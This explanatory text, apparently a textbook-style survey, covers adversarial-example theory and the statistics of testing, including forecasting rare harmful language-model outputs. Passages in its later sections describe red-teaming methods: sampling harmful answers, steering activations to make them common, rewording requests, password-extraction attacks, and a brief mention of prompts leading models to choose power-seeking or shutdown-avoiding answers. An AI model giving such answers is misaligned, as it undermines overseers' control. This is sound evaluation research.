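*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) drops the assumption that the classifier makes errors. The paper treats pictures as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and a classifier as a division of the cube into regions with one label each. If the region for a class fills no more than half of the cube, the other regions together fill at least half, so nearly the whole cube lies within a short distance of them. Nearly every point that the classifier assigns to this class is therefore close to a point with a different label.

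They also need an assumption about the pictures. The density of the class must nowhere exceed some bound *U*, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with a different answer, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its preceding inequality gives π.) With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. In 3,072 dimensions, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

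Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that pictures come from a generator, a function that turns a list of *d* Gaussian numbers into a picture. The generator must be smooth: in the simplest case, moving the list by some distance moves the picture by at most *L* times that distance. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the pictures, more than 80% of them lie within 2*L* of another generated picture that it labels differently. If pictures are scaled so that a typical one has a length of about √*d*, this distance is small when *L* is much smaller than √*d*. With *d* = 100 and *L* = 1, for example, the distance is at most 2, while a typical picture has a length of about 10. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that when two classifiers both have low error rates, the same small change usually alters both of their answers.

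Both theorems also apply to the true labelling, because neither is about errors. When a change to a picture changes the classifier's answer, the new answer may therefore be correct, as with the handwritten 3 that became an 8, unless the change was too small to affect the true label. But if the theorems' assumptions hold, most pictures have some change of that size that does affect the true label. So the theorems alone cannot show that a classifier makes any errors.

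Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence and write that either some small changes would also fool people, or natural images do not come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. The second seems much more likely when the changes are barely visible.

The density bound in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a picture is an independent random number, between 0 and ½ for night pictures and between ½ and 1 for day pictures. Each class then fills only one part in $2^{3072}$ of the cube, so *U* is $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Yet these classes are easy to separate robustly. A classifier that checks whether the average value is above ½ makes no errors, and changing its answer on a typical picture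 takes a shift of about 14. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the data distribution, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

### Measurements on image datasets

Whether photographs are concentrated is an empirical question. To show that they are not, a researcher has to find a region that contains a stated share of the pictures and has few other pictures nearby. If a classifier erred only in that region, few of the pictures it classified correctly would be close to an error.

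Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found a half-space that contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to it was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The errors on MNIST were therefore about five times closer than they had to be, whereas the networks' errors on the spheres had been about as far away as geometrically possible.

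Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched systematically for error regions that grow as little as possible when expanded. They covered the dense clusters of pictures with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjusted the boxes to limit its growth. For CIFAR-10, one region grew from 5.94% of test pictures to 18.13% when they allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

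Prescott and colleagues suspected that this method overestimated concentration, so they tested it on Gaussian data, where the right answer is known. Under one particular limit on the change, a region with a probability of 5% expands to at least 25.95%. The box method gave 89.75%, while their own method, which searches only half-spaces, gave 26.37%. On CIFAR-10, their method found a region that grew from 5.22% to only 6.28%.

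| CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 | Before the change | After the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Region built from boxes | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| Half-space | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| Region built from boxes, with an error rate closer to the trained model's | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| Network trained by Madry and colleagues to resist such changes | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The last row comes from a 2018 paper and is not a current record, but the comparison does not depend on which model holds the record. For a classifier with an error rate of about 5%, concentration accounts for vulnerability on at most about 6.3% of these pictures, so it cannot explain why a model fails on half of them. The gap is smaller on MNIST for one common limit on the change, where Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew to 8.28% and Madry and colleagues' network failed on 10.70%.

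These regions are sets of pictures, and nobody trained a classifier that errs on exactly those sets. Prescott and colleagues say that one can define such a classifier from the true labels, by giving the right answer outside the region and a wrong one inside it, but that it may not be learnable. Their result therefore shows that geometry does not rule out a robust classifier with a 5% error rate, but it doesn't show how to get one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

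An imperfect classifier has a worst-case dataset even if few ordinary inputs are close to its failures. For example, a classifier that failed exactly on a half-space containing the brightest 5% of pictures would be robust for nearly all ordinary inputs, but those bright pictures would be a worst-case dataset with 100% error.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* what the data must look like for robustness to be possible. They also use the word "concentration", but in a quite different sense, to mean that most of a class's probability lies in a tiny part of the input space. "Localisation" is a less confusing name for this.

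They prove that localisation is necessary. Scale the inputs to lie within a ball of radius 1, and suppose some classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of inputs even after the worst shift of length ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most

$$C e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is the volume of the inputs to which the classifier gives that label. The reason is that a robustly classified point must lie at least ε inside the boundary of its region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its boundary. For example, removing the outer tenth of a ball's radius in 3,072 dimensions leaves about one part in $10^{140}$ of its volume.

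Localisation is not enough, because two classes might occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own small set, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under the worst shift of length ε. It gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, except where these enlarged sets overlap. The night and day pictures meet this condition. This result is consistent with the 2018 theorems, which give useful bounds only when the data are spread out more evenly.

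Pal and colleagues mention a degenerate case that shows how little high robust accuracy can mean. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a program that always answers "dog" is wrong about every cat, but its robust accuracy is still 95% because no perturbation can change its answer.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, so that the number of dimensions varied while the content stayed the same. The distortion needed to fool a given share of pictures fell as resolution increased, for several kinds of network, including some designed to be more robust. At higher resolution, each class also took up an exponentially smaller share of the input space, which moves the data further from the assumptions of the 2018 theorems and towards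 the condition that Pal and colleagues showed to be necessary. Localisation alone might therefore have suggested the opposite result, that larger pictures should be easier to defend.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether these failures are caused by the interaction between geometry and the data or by the design of neural networks. Either could be the cause even if a theorem shows that a robust classifier exists, because ordinary training may never find it. But the inevitability theorems can't explain the failures if their assumptions become less accurate as attacks become easier.

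The Gaussian case shows why attacks that aim for one particular wrong label need not be much harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. Moving 99% of points into a region of probability one half takes a shift of 2.33. Moving them into the region of a single label among 1,000, with probability 0.1%, takes a shift of 5.42. The extra 3.09 is 5.6% of a typical point's length in 3,072 dimensions and only 0.8% in 150,528. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the extra distortion was also small, and it shrank as pictures got larger.

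### Networks with random weights

Other theorems need almost no assumptions about the data. For any one input *x*, if the network's weights are drawn at random, as they are before training, some small shift of *x* will very probably change the network's answer.

The simplest such network multiplies each of the *d* input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and answers according to whether the total is positive. If the weights are standard Gaussian draws, the total is typically about as large as ‖*x*‖, the length of *x*. The weight vector has a length of about √*d*, so shifting *x* by a distance *s* in the direction of that vector or opposite to it changes the total by about *s*√*d*. A shift of about ‖*x*‖/√*d* is therefore usually enough to change the answer. For an input of 3,072 numbers, this is about 1.8% of ‖*x*‖.

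Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that roughly the same distance is enough for random networks with several layers, provided that each layer is narrower than the one before it and connects to all of that layer's units. Bartlett and colleagues weakened the condition on width, and Montanari and Wu removed it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a picture.

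Daniely's proof also uses concentration of measure, but applies it to rotations instead of data. Rotating the input does not change the probabilities of a random network's answers, so a fixed input to a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. Because rotations in high dimensions are concentrated, most rotated copies of the input lie close to a copy that gets the opposite answer. The proof works for a single photograph, even if photographs as a whole are not concentrated.

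Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a way to find the shift, which Daniely's proof does not. They prove that a single step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, changes the answer with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step has length of order ‖*x*‖/√*d*, which is essentially the shortest possible. The step works because the output at *x* is not very large, the gradient there is not very small, and the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. The proof requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and it excludes ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total is negative. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to cover ReLU too.

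It is unclear how much of this carries over to trained networks. An untrained network has not learned any labels, so a changed answer is as likely to be a correction as a mistake. Training also adjusts the weights to the data, so the argument from rotations no longer applies. The convolutional theorems also fit photographs poorly, because they require many numbers at each position and a colour photograph has only three.

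The theorems show that a small change to an input can already change a network's answer when training begins, so a flaw in the training data isn't needed to explain it. Training may not remove this sensitivity. Gilmer and colleagues' network on the spheres started with no errors and acquired some while its average loss was falling. Daniely cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist in trained networks, but these proofs cover only networks with two layers. For the much deeper networks that people use to classify photographs, the evidence for nearby failures comes from experiments.

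## What a test-set score can and cannot show

A test-set score is good evidence only about the average error rate over the distribution that supplied the test items. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 200 errors among 10,000 pictures, the true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, because sampling error would rarely exceed 0.3 points. This assumes that the draws were independent, the labels are correct, and the developer did not use the test set to choose the model.

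The score is much weaker evidence that the model has no class of inputs on which it reliably fails. People can miss such a class because the test set contains too few samples of it, because an average hides it, because the distribution changes after testing, or because they mistake the model's errors on it for bad labels. A larger test set helps only with the shortage of samples.

### Failures too rare to sample

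Suppose a model fails on every input of some class, and a random draw belongs to that class with probability *p*. One draw misses the class with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Suppose the class makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs and the test set has 10,000 items. Then *np* is 0.1, and the test set misses the class about 90% of the time. If people later use the model 10 million times, about 100 of their inputs will belong to the class, and the model will get all of them wrong. A developer would need about 300,000 test items for a 95% chance of including even one such input. Even then, it would be a single error among thousands, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a pattern.

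The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a failure that never occurred in testing. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results is again $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three:

| Test items with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
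|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The 95% describes the method, in that a model whose true failure rate is above 3/*n* would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that a particular model's rate is below 3/*n*, since that also depends on how likely such failures seemed before the test.

Even very low failure rates matter for widely used language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day, and ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence would take 3 million tests without a failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman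 (2026) expect events nobody observed during development to become prominent once the public uses a model.

### Averages and changes of distribution

A model can do badly on a class of inputs that is common enough to sample without the score showing it. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test pictures show ships in fog, and the model misses 35 of them. Those 35 errors are ample evidence of a serious weakness, but the developer counts them together with 165 others and reports an error rate of 2%. Testing on a million pictures would make the 2% more precise but still wouldn't reveal the problem with fog. To find it, someone has to think of ships in fog as a possible slice and count the errors on those pictures separately.

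Counting errors separately for each type of picture also makes the samples too small again. If the model had made no errors on the 50 foggy pictures, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to about 6% on foggy pictures in general.

Now suppose a port buys the model, and 40% of the port's pictures show ships in fog. If the model still gets 70% of those pictures and about 1.7% of the rest wrong, its overall error rate rises from 2% to about 29%. The original estimate was accurate for the distribution it came from, and a larger sample from that distribution would have given 2% again.

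The rule of three has the same limitation. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for new draws from the distribution that the testers sampled. If a class of inputs had zero probability during testing and appeared only later, the testers could not have found it, however many draws they made.

### Real errors dismissed as bad labels

When a model gets 95% or more on an old test set, developers often blame the remaining errors on faulty labels. They are partly right for many test sets, but CIFAR-10 has too few confirmed bad labels to explain most of the model's 200 errors.

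*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examines the same excuse as applied to language models. Developers compare models on published test sets called benchmarks. When scores on a benchmark stop rising, often at 90–95%, developers call it saturated and move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues argue that this leaves developers with no incentive to get the last few per cent right.

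They took questions from fifteen saturated benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and pictures. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model disagreed with the official answer. If the official answer was wrong, they corrected it. If the question contradicted itself, lacked necessary information or had several defensible answers, they removed it. (For the picture questions, they relabelled everything.) This reduced 3,662 questions to 3,000. They then counted the errors of 24 models, some of which were the same model at different settings. These results are from three of the benchmarks:

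| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Official answer corrected | Average errors per model before cleaning | Average errors per model after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions caused about three-quarters of the recorded errors on SVAMP, half on GSM8K and a tenth on Winograd WSC. They did not account for every GSM8K error, even though about 9% of the sampled questions were faulty and leading models had reported error rates of only about 3–5%, because models often gave the official answer to a faulty question and a wrong answer to a sound one. After the faulty questions were removed, all 24 models still got at least one GSM8K question wrong. The best model overall, OpenAI's o1 at its highest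 setting, made errors on five of the fifteen cleaned benchmarks.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on the same questions. The finding about how people read benchmark scores does not depend on whether they do.

Some of the errors that the noise had hidden were systematic. One reading question asked which of two events happened second, and several models answered with the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions in the same form, and three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) got over 85% of them wrong. The models sometimes stated the correct order of events and then gave the wrong answer.

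In another error, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 school buses, then rounded this whole number up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made the same mistake 20% of the time. The models answered with some randomness, so a single wrong answer could have been a fluke. But the errors recurred on new questions, so they were not flukes, and a description drawn from one error could predict others.

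The cleaning procedure misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the official answer. Vendrow and colleagues also warn that some of the cleaned benchmarks have as few as 100 questions, which may not be enough to distinguish a model that never errs from one that errs 1% of the time. A model with a 1% error rate would have a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly.

### Forecasting from near misses

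A developer who cannot run millions of test items can try to get more information from each one. A language model usually chooses its output at random, with some outputs more likely than others. If a test samples one output per query, a query that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts will usually pass, and so will one that does so once in a billion attempts, but the first is much closer to failure.

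Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They define the elicitation probability of a query *x* as the chance that one sampled output *o* shows a stated behaviour:

$$p_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}[B(o) = 1]$$

*M*(*x*) is the model's distribution of outputs for the query *x*, and *B*(*o*) is 1 if the output *o* shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

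Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the worst that a developer should expect among *n* queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct, if noisy, estimate of *Q*(1,000), but a deployment with 100,000 queries depends on *Q*(100,000). To bridge the gap, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns regardless of what the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and proceed as follows:

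1. They convert each elicitation probability to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_{\text{elicit}})$, which rises as the probability rises.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, they estimate the share *S* of queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
3. They fit a straight line $\ln S = a\psi + b$ to these ten points.
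4. They set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and convert this score back to a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of *b*, which does not follow from its own equation for the line.)

For example, suppose that the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-3}$. The exponent halves when the queries become ten times rarer. A straight line in *ψ* means this pattern continues, so the forecast is $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%, for one in 100,000. A developer who saw nothing worse than about one harmful output in 1,000 attempts would expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that produces harmful output in about 18% of attempts.

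Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which another model had generated. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the results with 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the highest. They measured the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

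| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a stated elicitation probability, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure when each query gets one output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts were more accurate when the test set was larger.

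The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would do so about half the time.

In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one fixed text or keyword, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast fairly accurately whether a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would lead the model to choose answers about seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions.

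All of this assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would take a lot of resources.

### Rare outputs to a single query

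The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and very low probabilities take many samples to measure. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of about $10^{-5}$ may take around a million samples.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a tester misses by looking at only one output per request. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the training. When each model gave only its most likely output, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automated judge, which can make mistakes, decided which answers were harmful.

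To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the alteration. If *p* is the original model's probability of an output, *q* is the altered model's probability, and *h* is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

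$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

A harmful answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

Liu and colleagues instead keep the original model. They have it write many partial answers, sort these by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, and continue several copies of the promising ones while dropping some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original probability, so the quality of the sorting affects how many samples they need but doesn't bias the final estimate. If the developer later changes the definition of a harmful answer, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate, whereas samples from a model altered to produce one kind of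 harm may be useless for another.

Both methods give a number for one exact wording of one query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. So a precise figure for a single wording is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

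They therefore also forecast the worst case for unseen queries. If a share *F* of queries have elicitation probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. They estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and their forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, which put wordings of the same request on both sides and, by design, gave both sides the same distribution.

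### Scoring the estimates

Estimation methods are hard to rank because squared error and log-based measures both have flaws when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$ and a method estimates $10^{-8}$, the squared error is almost zero, even though the estimate is too low by a factor of 100. The error is large on a log-based measure, but such measures become infinite when a method finds no failures and returns zero.

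Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that remains finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is

$$\int_q^p (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when *p* is zero. A weighting then makes the same relative error count about equally for rare and very rare events. The exponent *α* sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At *α* = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At *α* = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large as for the high one.

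Parulekar and Liu compared methods on a task close to ordinary classification, in which small language models read random strings of tokens (word fragments) and always output the most likely next token. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token would be output, for tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method scored better than an earlier one by Wu and Hilton on two of the three models, and about the same on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, the earlier method scored better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid underestimating a risk might therefore choose the less accurate method.

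The true values in this comparison came from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ would occur only about four times in that many samples, so its supposed true value has an uncertainty of about 48%. The models had at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that such estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify that a model is safe.

### Rare kinds of input

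Forecasts from near misses work when the worst inputs in deployment are more extreme examples of what the test set already contains, but they can fail badly when those inputs are of a different kind. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. The behaviour they forecast was starting the reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

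This seems to contradict the earlier finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low, but Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis offers an explanation. Random variation in the few highest scores usually raises the forecast, which fits the earlier result, while a rare kind of input missing from the test set lowers it. The earlier queries for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, so they probably varied much less than real users' prompts.

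In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. By the formula for missing a class, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line through the highest test scores describes only the weak attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

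Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. This training produces a new model, so it doesn't help anyone assess an existing one as it stands.

In that example, the test and deployment data had the same distribution, and a large enough test set would have solved the problem. The problem is worse when the distribution changes between test and deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores. For example, if one query in 10 million is of a new and dangerous kind, the averages hardly change,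 but a billion queries will include about 100 of that kind.

Forecasting can therefore make up for a shortage of samples if the rare failures continue a trend in the test scores, but it cannot correct for a change in distribution that the test data do not contain. Schwarzer and Niekum got accurate forecasts for the changed prompts by training the model on samples from both the old and the new distribution, but a developer testing before release may have no samples from the new one.

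## Patterns of error observed without an adversary

The errors in a worst-case dataset may have nothing in common. To find out whether they do, a developer has to restrict which groups of items to consider. For example, the developer can consider only groups defined by stated attributes, such as the weather in a photograph or the age of a patient. The error rate on the worst group of a given size can then be far below min(1, *R*/*a*), the limit when an adversary may choose individual items.

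### The worst group that attributes can define

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give a method for estimating how bad the worst group is. The user chooses the attributes *Z*. A subpopulation may be any part of the data that makes up at least a share *a* of it, as long as membership depends only on *Z*. If *μ*(*Z*) is the model's average loss on inputs with attributes *Z*, the worst-case loss is

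$$W_a = \sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)] = \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\right] + \eta$$

Here *Q* ranges over the permitted subpopulations, *η* is the value of *μ*(*Z*) that marks off the worst share *a* of the inputs, and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. This amounts to sorting the inputs by the average loss for their attributes and averaging that loss over the worst share *a*.

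Suppose the attributes are the object and the weather, and the CIFAR-10 classifier again makes 200 errors on 10,000 pictures. It misclassifies 70% of 50 ships in fog and 20% of 150 cats in snow, and its other 135 errors are spread evenly over the remaining 9,800 pictures. The worst 2% consists of the foggy ships and the snowy cats, with 65 errors among 200 pictures, or 32.5%. The formula gives the same figure. The threshold *η* is 20%, and the foggy ships, a quarter of the group, exceed it by 50 points, which adds 12.5 points. An adversary who could pick individual pictures would reach 100% by choosing the 200 that the classifier gets wrong.

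In practice nobody knows *μ*(*Z*). Each picture supplies a single loss, and with many attributes there may be only one picture for any particular combination. Li and colleagues therefore estimate it as follows:

1. Divide labelled data that the model did not train on into several parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the others, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from *Z*.
3. In the part set aside, pick the share *a* of items with the highest predicted loss, and average those predictions.
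4. Add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of the picked items.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

The fourth step corrects a bias that arises because the items with the highest predicted losses tend to include those whose losses the second model has overestimated. After the correction, the estimate is essentially the actual average loss on the items that the second model ranked worst. The second model was not trained on those losses, so the average cannot be high merely because the items were chosen for their errors. The estimate can still be too low. If the second model fails to learn that foggy ships are hard, it will rank other pictures worst. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* with *n* items, provided that the second model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

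A developer who cannot settle on a group size can instead set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share *a* at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. If the limit in the example is an error rate of 10%, this share is about 7%. Every group that can be defined by object and weather and is at least that large then has an error rate of 10% or less.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of *Z*. If *Z* has too few attributes, the method can miss a group on which the classifier does poorly. If it includes the whole input and its label, the adversary can again choose individual items.

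Limiting the size of the group does not make it realistic either. When Thams and colleagues look for the worst 20% of records in their hospital example, while keeping the mix of patients fixed, they get the same implausible testing habits as with no size limit. They prefer to limit how far a named habit can change. For instance, if the log-odds of ordering a test may rise by at most 1, a patient's chance of being tested can rise from 20% to about 40%. An analyst can then estimate the loss by reweighting the existing records, but has to guess in advance which habit will change.

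Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a very similar estimator at about the same time, but Li and colleagues say that it does not properly remove the bias and that its proof contains errors. Both estimators apply the same correction to the predicted losses, but Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate *η* from the other parts of the data and insert it, while Li and colleagues recalculate it on the part set aside. Li and colleagues argue that an inserted *η* needs its own correction. This may matter less than it sounds, because the correct *η* also minimises the right-hand side of the formula, so a small error in it should hardly change the result.

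### Drug doses and satellite pictures

Li and colleagues first tried the method on models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. The researchers compared four common kinds of model on records of 4,788 patients, using all the patient data as attributes. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. Errors also varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone, so a developer who checked one attribute at a time could have missed the worst groups.

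Their second experiment tested whether the estimate helps a developer choose between models that look equally good. The models sorted satellite pictures into 62 kinds of building and land use. Three were conventional networks, and the fourth was a version of CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses from 11,483 pictures taken up to 2013, with attributes such as location and cloud cover. They then checked the models on 22,108 pictures from 2016 to 2018:

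| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Loss 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–18 | Loss in Africa 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The models had nearly the same accuracy on the older pictures. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the groups got smaller. CLIP did turn out best on the later pictures.

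This is encouraging, but it is one choice among four models on one dataset, and Li and colleagues already had reason from earlier research to expect CLIP to be robust. CLIP's lead is also much larger in loss than in accuracy. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and CLIP's was far lower than the other models' on the African pictures. But CLIP still mislabelled 62% of those pictures, compared with 67–69% for the others.

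### Finding groups that nobody has named

The method of Li and colleagues needs a table of attributes, which most picture collections lack. Slice discovery methods try to find the groups from the pictures and the model's errors. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Represent each picture as a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. Group pictures that are similar and that the model gets wrong in similar ways.
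3. Describe each group in words.
4. Collect new pictures that fit the description, and check whether the model fails on them too.

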